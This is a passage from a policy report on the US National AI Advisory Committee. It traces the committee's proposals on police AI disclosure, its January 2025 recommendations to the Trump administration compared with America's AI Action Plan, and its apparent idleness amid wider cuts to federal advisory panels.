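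In February 2024 the subcommittee proposed narrowing both exceptions. It wanted "a strong presumption in favor of public disclosure" for every police use of AI, as quoted in FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory*. An agency could withhold only information that would substantially undermine ongoing investigations or endanger officers or the public. Bambauer said an agency would also need clearance from its Chief AI Officer, a post the committee had promoted in its Year One report, to use the exception.

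OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required agencies to identify which uses in the inventory affected people's rights or safety, and to publish totals for uses they did not list individually. The public can therefore see how many uses an agency left out, but not which ones. The memorandum also let agencies omit uses that law or government-wide policy prevented them from sharing, a looser test than the subcommittee wanted.

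The subcommittee probably deserves little credit for these changes. OMB had already asked for more information on uses that affect rights or safety in its draft of November 2023, three months before the subcommittee made its proposals. Others were also pressing OMB, including the Policing Project, which filed a comment calling for sound governance of police AI.

Agencies must still publish an inventory every year under M-25-21, the replacement memorandum of April 2025. Congress had separately required inventories in a December 2022 law.

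### Policies, reports and field tests for police tools

The public can learn from an inventory entry that a tool exists, but little about how officers may use it or how often they do. The subcommittee proposed a separate document to fill each gap. NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommended that law enforcement agencies write a policy for every tool that affects rights or safety, and publish it if the tool belonged in the inventory. An agency could therefore keep the policy secret for any tool it was allowed to leave out of the inventory, which made the exceptions even more important.

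The other document was an annual usage summary. NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) recommends including enough detail for readers to judge "the extent and nature" of an agency's AI use. Fuller information about the scope and quality of police AI could help reassure Americans, according to Biometric Update's *US AI Advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use*. A resident who knew only that a department had facial recognition software might imagine constant scanning.

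M-24-10 and its replacement contain neither requirement in the form the committee proposed. But both memos require testing before agencies use high-risk AI, which is close to the subcommittee's last recommendation, on field tests. FedScoop reported that this idea began as a checklist for trying out a tool before a police force fully adopts it. A vendor's accuracy figures cannot show how a tool performs with a city's own cameras, or whether officers trust its matches too much.

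Bambauer told FedScoop that one police department had tested the AI tools in its real-time crime center and found the process easy. It "gave them great confidence", she said. One willing department is weak evidence that thousands of others would accept the extra work, and many of them have no staff to run a trial. The final recommendation is dated September 2024, six months after M-24-10 told federal agencies to test such systems under real conditions.

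Two other projects seem to have stalled. In April 2024 all six subcommittee members present voted to back statewide repositories of body camera footage for academic researchers to study, according to minutes from NAIAC (2024). In July the subcommittee drafted NAIAC's *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). NIST's archive, which runs to January 2025, lists no final version of either.

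Even full adoption by OMB would have left out most American police, because city and county forces answer to local and state governments.

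## The January 2025 report and what became of the committee

On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump took office, the committee met online and voted for a set of recommendations to the new administration. NAIAC titled the draft *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*. The committee has held no known public meeting since then.

The introduction wrongly says that Trump signed the committee's founding law on 20 December 2019. He vetoed the defense act that contained it, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

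### Ten priorities for the new administration

The draft covers ten areas: the workforce, public understanding of AI, education, science, health, government, small businesses and nonprofits, AI governance, "AI for the American People" and law enforcement. The five aims that recur across these areas are competitiveness and innovation, government capacity and AI literacy, national priorities such as health care, partnerships with the private sector, and American leadership in AI governance.

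Many of the proposals are for a task force, a strategy or an event. Some of the more concrete ones were:

- a summit of federal, state and local officials on AI and jobs within a year, and a strategy to give displaced workers retraining and easier access to public benefits
- a version of the AI RMF for schools, which the Education Department would develop with NIST
- a shared system for testing AI models before agencies use them, modeled on FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services
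- a Small Business Administration task force, with a director within 180 days and a plan by September 2025
- a White House task force on AI-assisted scams, stalking and blackmail, which would also consider regulating tools that create fake nude images

The committee again asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute. It compared the institute's budget of about $10 million with the $290 billion that venture capitalists had put into AI over five years, though private investment is a poor guide to how much a testing institute needs.

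The committee also wanted the administration to announce a list of AI priorities, and an ambitious project to pursue one of them, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. This left the administration only weeks after the vote to act on the proposal.

### How the emphasis changed

The Year One report opened with trustworthy AI and asked for more money to enforce civil rights law. The 2025 draft opens with the workforce, puts governance eighth and has no section on civil rights. The term "civil rights" appears only in footnotes, in quotations from an executive order that Trump signed in December 2020. The first of the draft's five aims is "Promoting U.S. Competitiveness and Innovation", which includes a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the law that paid for veterans' education after the Second World War.

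The change is greatest on law enforcement. The committee's earlier recommendations would have required police to disclose and test their own AI tools. The new section repeats none of them and instead covers criminals who use AI against the public. It does warn that a crackdown could threaten free speech and other liberties.

The draft keeps some of the older concerns but words them differently. It says private companies lack the incentive to build AI for people "left behind by technology", and it proposes "public AI" systems. It calls for special attention to women and underrepresented communities in AI education, and cites the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a basis for federal ethics guidelines. Several proposals come from the Year One report, including a fully staffed NAIIO, the multilateral research institute and wider use of the AI RMF abroad.

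The report's introduction says that members developed the recommendations "to align with the administration's stated AI priorities". The executive orders it cites to show this all come from Trump's first term. It does not mention the order that Trump signed on 23 January 2025, five days before the vote, and that led to a new national AI plan.

The committee could only persuade, so adapting its message to a new President was reasonable. But doing so makes its influence harder to detect. If the committee chose proposals because the administration already favored them, later agreement is weak evidence that anyone followed its advice.

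At the meeting, committee chair Miriam Vogel called the recommendations "the start of a dialog", according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. She added that many of the new staff had been involved with the committee since it began.

The committee does not appear to have published a final version. The copy in the Digital Government Hub, an online library, is still marked "draft" and "pre-decisional". NIST's archive stops at 21 January, a week before the vote. It links to saved copies of papers formerly on ai.gov, the government's AI website. FedScoop described the committee as delivering its list to the President, but there is no public record of the White House receiving or answering it.

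### Comparison with America's AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The table compares four of the committee's proposals with the plan's text, as copied in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial version in a database of AI laws and policies.

| January 2025 draft | Action Plan | Match |
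|---|---|---|
| Publish guidelines for evaluating AI, and increase funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute | NIST publishes guidelines for agencies' own evaluations and helps develop the science of testing, with no budget set | Close on the work, but not on money |
| Extend and further fund the NAIRR pilot | Build a "lean and sustainable" capability to operate the NAIRR | Close |
| Retrain displaced workers and simplify their access to food, health and housing support | Fund rapid retraining and create a research hub on AI and jobs | Partial |
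| Spread the AI RMF abroad and align with international efforts on AI governance | Remove several topics from the AI RMF and resist "burdensome regulations" from international bodies | Mostly opposed |

The last row shows a disagreement. The committee listed a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large democracies, among the efforts that called for global alignment. The Action Plan names the G7 among the bodies behind AI proposals and states that too many of these efforts favor regulation or vague "codes of conduct".

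The three closer matches do not establish that the committee had any influence. NIST was already working on evaluation, the NAIRR pilot was a year old, and retraining is a standard response to job losses. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, so some overlap with any broad set of AI proposals was likely.

The plan's chapters on innovation and infrastructure do not mention the advisory committee. Neither does the account of the plan's origins in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a January hearing. The paper says that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, and that the plan agrees with many of the 89 recommendations in a December 2024 report by a House task force on AI. The omission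 is telling because the hearing was meant to help Congress renew the law that created the advisory committee.

The committee's ideas could still have reached the Action Plan through personal contacts. Its draft recommended a senior White House leader for AI and gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's first-term chief technology officer, as an example. Kratsios became OSTP's director in March 2025 and oversaw the Action Plan, but no official has publicly credited the committee with any part of the plan.

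Outside the plan, the nearest match is in education. The committee had proposed a national literacy campaign and "Education Hackathons" to develop teaching tools. In April 2025 Trump created an AI Education Task Force and a Presidential AI Challenge for students and teachers, though again there is no evidence of a direct link.

### No known meetings, but no termination

The public record since the committee's current charter is thin:

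- **13 September 2024:** Commerce filed the charter. It expires after four years, in September 2028, unless the government renews or ends it earlier.
- **28 January 2025:** The committee approved its draft report.
- **Spring 2025:** The first members' three-year terms ended.
- **April 2025:** In a NIST notice requesting nominations, the committee was one of ten "existing" panels.
- **After July 2025:** NIST issued another call for nominations, which says members may also be asked about topics in the Action Plan.
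- **July 2026:** NIST updated the committee's web page, which still showed no scheduled meeting and no list of members. The page was unchanged in November.

No public document shows that Commerce dismissed or reappointed the first members. The department could have dismissed them at any time, because under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) they serve at the Secretary's discretion. But they were still members at the time of the January vote. Most likely their terms ran out and Commerce did not replace them.

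The four members added in September 2024 received three-year terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024), so their terms would last until September 2027 unless they resigned or Commerce removed them. These are the latest appointments on public record.

The charter requires at least nine members and two meetings a year. If those four are the only members left, the committee is five short of its minimum. Commerce may have appointed others without announcing it, since NIST gives out names only on request. But a working committee would have to hold public meetings, and none is known to have taken place since January 2025.

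The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* page marks many panels as "Terminated", but not NAIAC. Commerce ended 14 panels on 28 February 2025, saying that they had fulfilled their purposes, and four more that September. The first 14 were all discretionary, meaning the department could choose whether to keep them.

A different federal panel that worked on AI did close. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had a committee that began studying responsible use of AI in late 2024. The agency's acting head ended it in February 2025, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order*. The article calls the committee statutory, probably in error, because an agency head cannot end a committee that a statute requires.

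### Is a report overdue?

Whether the committee has missed its three-yearly reporting deadline depends on which of its publications count.

On a strict reading, only the Year One report of May 2023 qualifies, because it proposed 24 new actions, while the Year Two report collected advice the committee had already given. On that reading, the next report was due by May 2026, and the committee has missed the deadline.

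On a looser reading, the Year Two report of May 2024 also counts, because the findings and recommendations required by the statute do not have to be new. That would move the deadline to May 2027. This reading fits the wording somewhat better, provided the report went to the President and the ten congressional committees named in the law.

The January 2025 draft could extend the deadline further, to early 2028, but only if the government delivered it. Under the charter, reports reach the President and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce, so the committee cannot complete this duty without the department's help. The law places the duty on the committee, not the Secretary, and sets no penalty, so if the committee has no members, no one can write a report or be held responsible for its absence.

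### The wider cuts to advisory committees

The committee went quiet during an unusually large cut to federal advisory panels. The government ended about 160 of them, roughly 15% of the total, in the fiscal year to September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Six of those closed under Biden. Closures had averaged 39 a year since 1997, and earlier administrations had usually created more panels than they closed. In July 2026, NPR (2026) reported that the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 panels.

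These counts understate the change, because an agency can leave a panel idle without closing it. An agency acting alone can idle, but not close, many of the more than 580 panels that Congress created. Bloomberg Law found numerous panels left idle but not closed, including about a dozen at the Department of Homeland Security, which had removed all their members. NAIAC appears to be idle too, though there is no sign of a mass dismissal.

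The administration's main argument is that many panels are unnecessary. In his February 2025 order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, Trump presented the cuts as a way to reduce waste, fraud and abuse. During his first term, officials had complained that too many unaccountable committees slowed regulation. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also cited conflicts of interest on health panels.

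Critics reply that the advice is hard to replace, and David Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, said it is nearly free. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who led a NASA panel on astrophysics, said the biggest loss was "transparency and accountability". Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, found the cuts puzzling even from the administration's point of view, because conservative presidents have used outside panels as a counterweight to career officials.

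The cost argument is weak for NAIAC. Its charter estimates operating costs of about $750,000 a year, plus the equivalent of two full-time staff, and members work unpaid. The concern about conflicts of interest is stronger, since half of the first members came from industry, but the Secretary could have addressed it by appointing different members. No official has given any reason for leaving the committee idle.

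The administration still seeks some outside advice on AI. In February 2026 the Energy Department appointed a new 21-person science committee that included AI experts from NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026).

### Who advises the President on AI now

The main outside panel is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which covers all of science and technology. In March 2026 Trump appointed its first 13 members, who include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Reuters (2026) described all 13 as coming from industry and said the council would advise on AI policy. NAIAC also had many industry members, but they served alongside academics, a union official and civil rights advocates.

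The other body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of government officials. In October 2026, Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Its job is to coordinate the government's engagement with AI, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. FACA covers panels of outside advisers, so a group made up only of officials does not have to meet in public or balance its membership.

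The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to do its work. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of AI models.

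When the White House wanted outside advice on AI risk, it turned to PCAST, even though Congress had told NAIAC to advise on safety, security and accountability, among other subjects. NAIAC's charter also lets the President request a meeting at any time.
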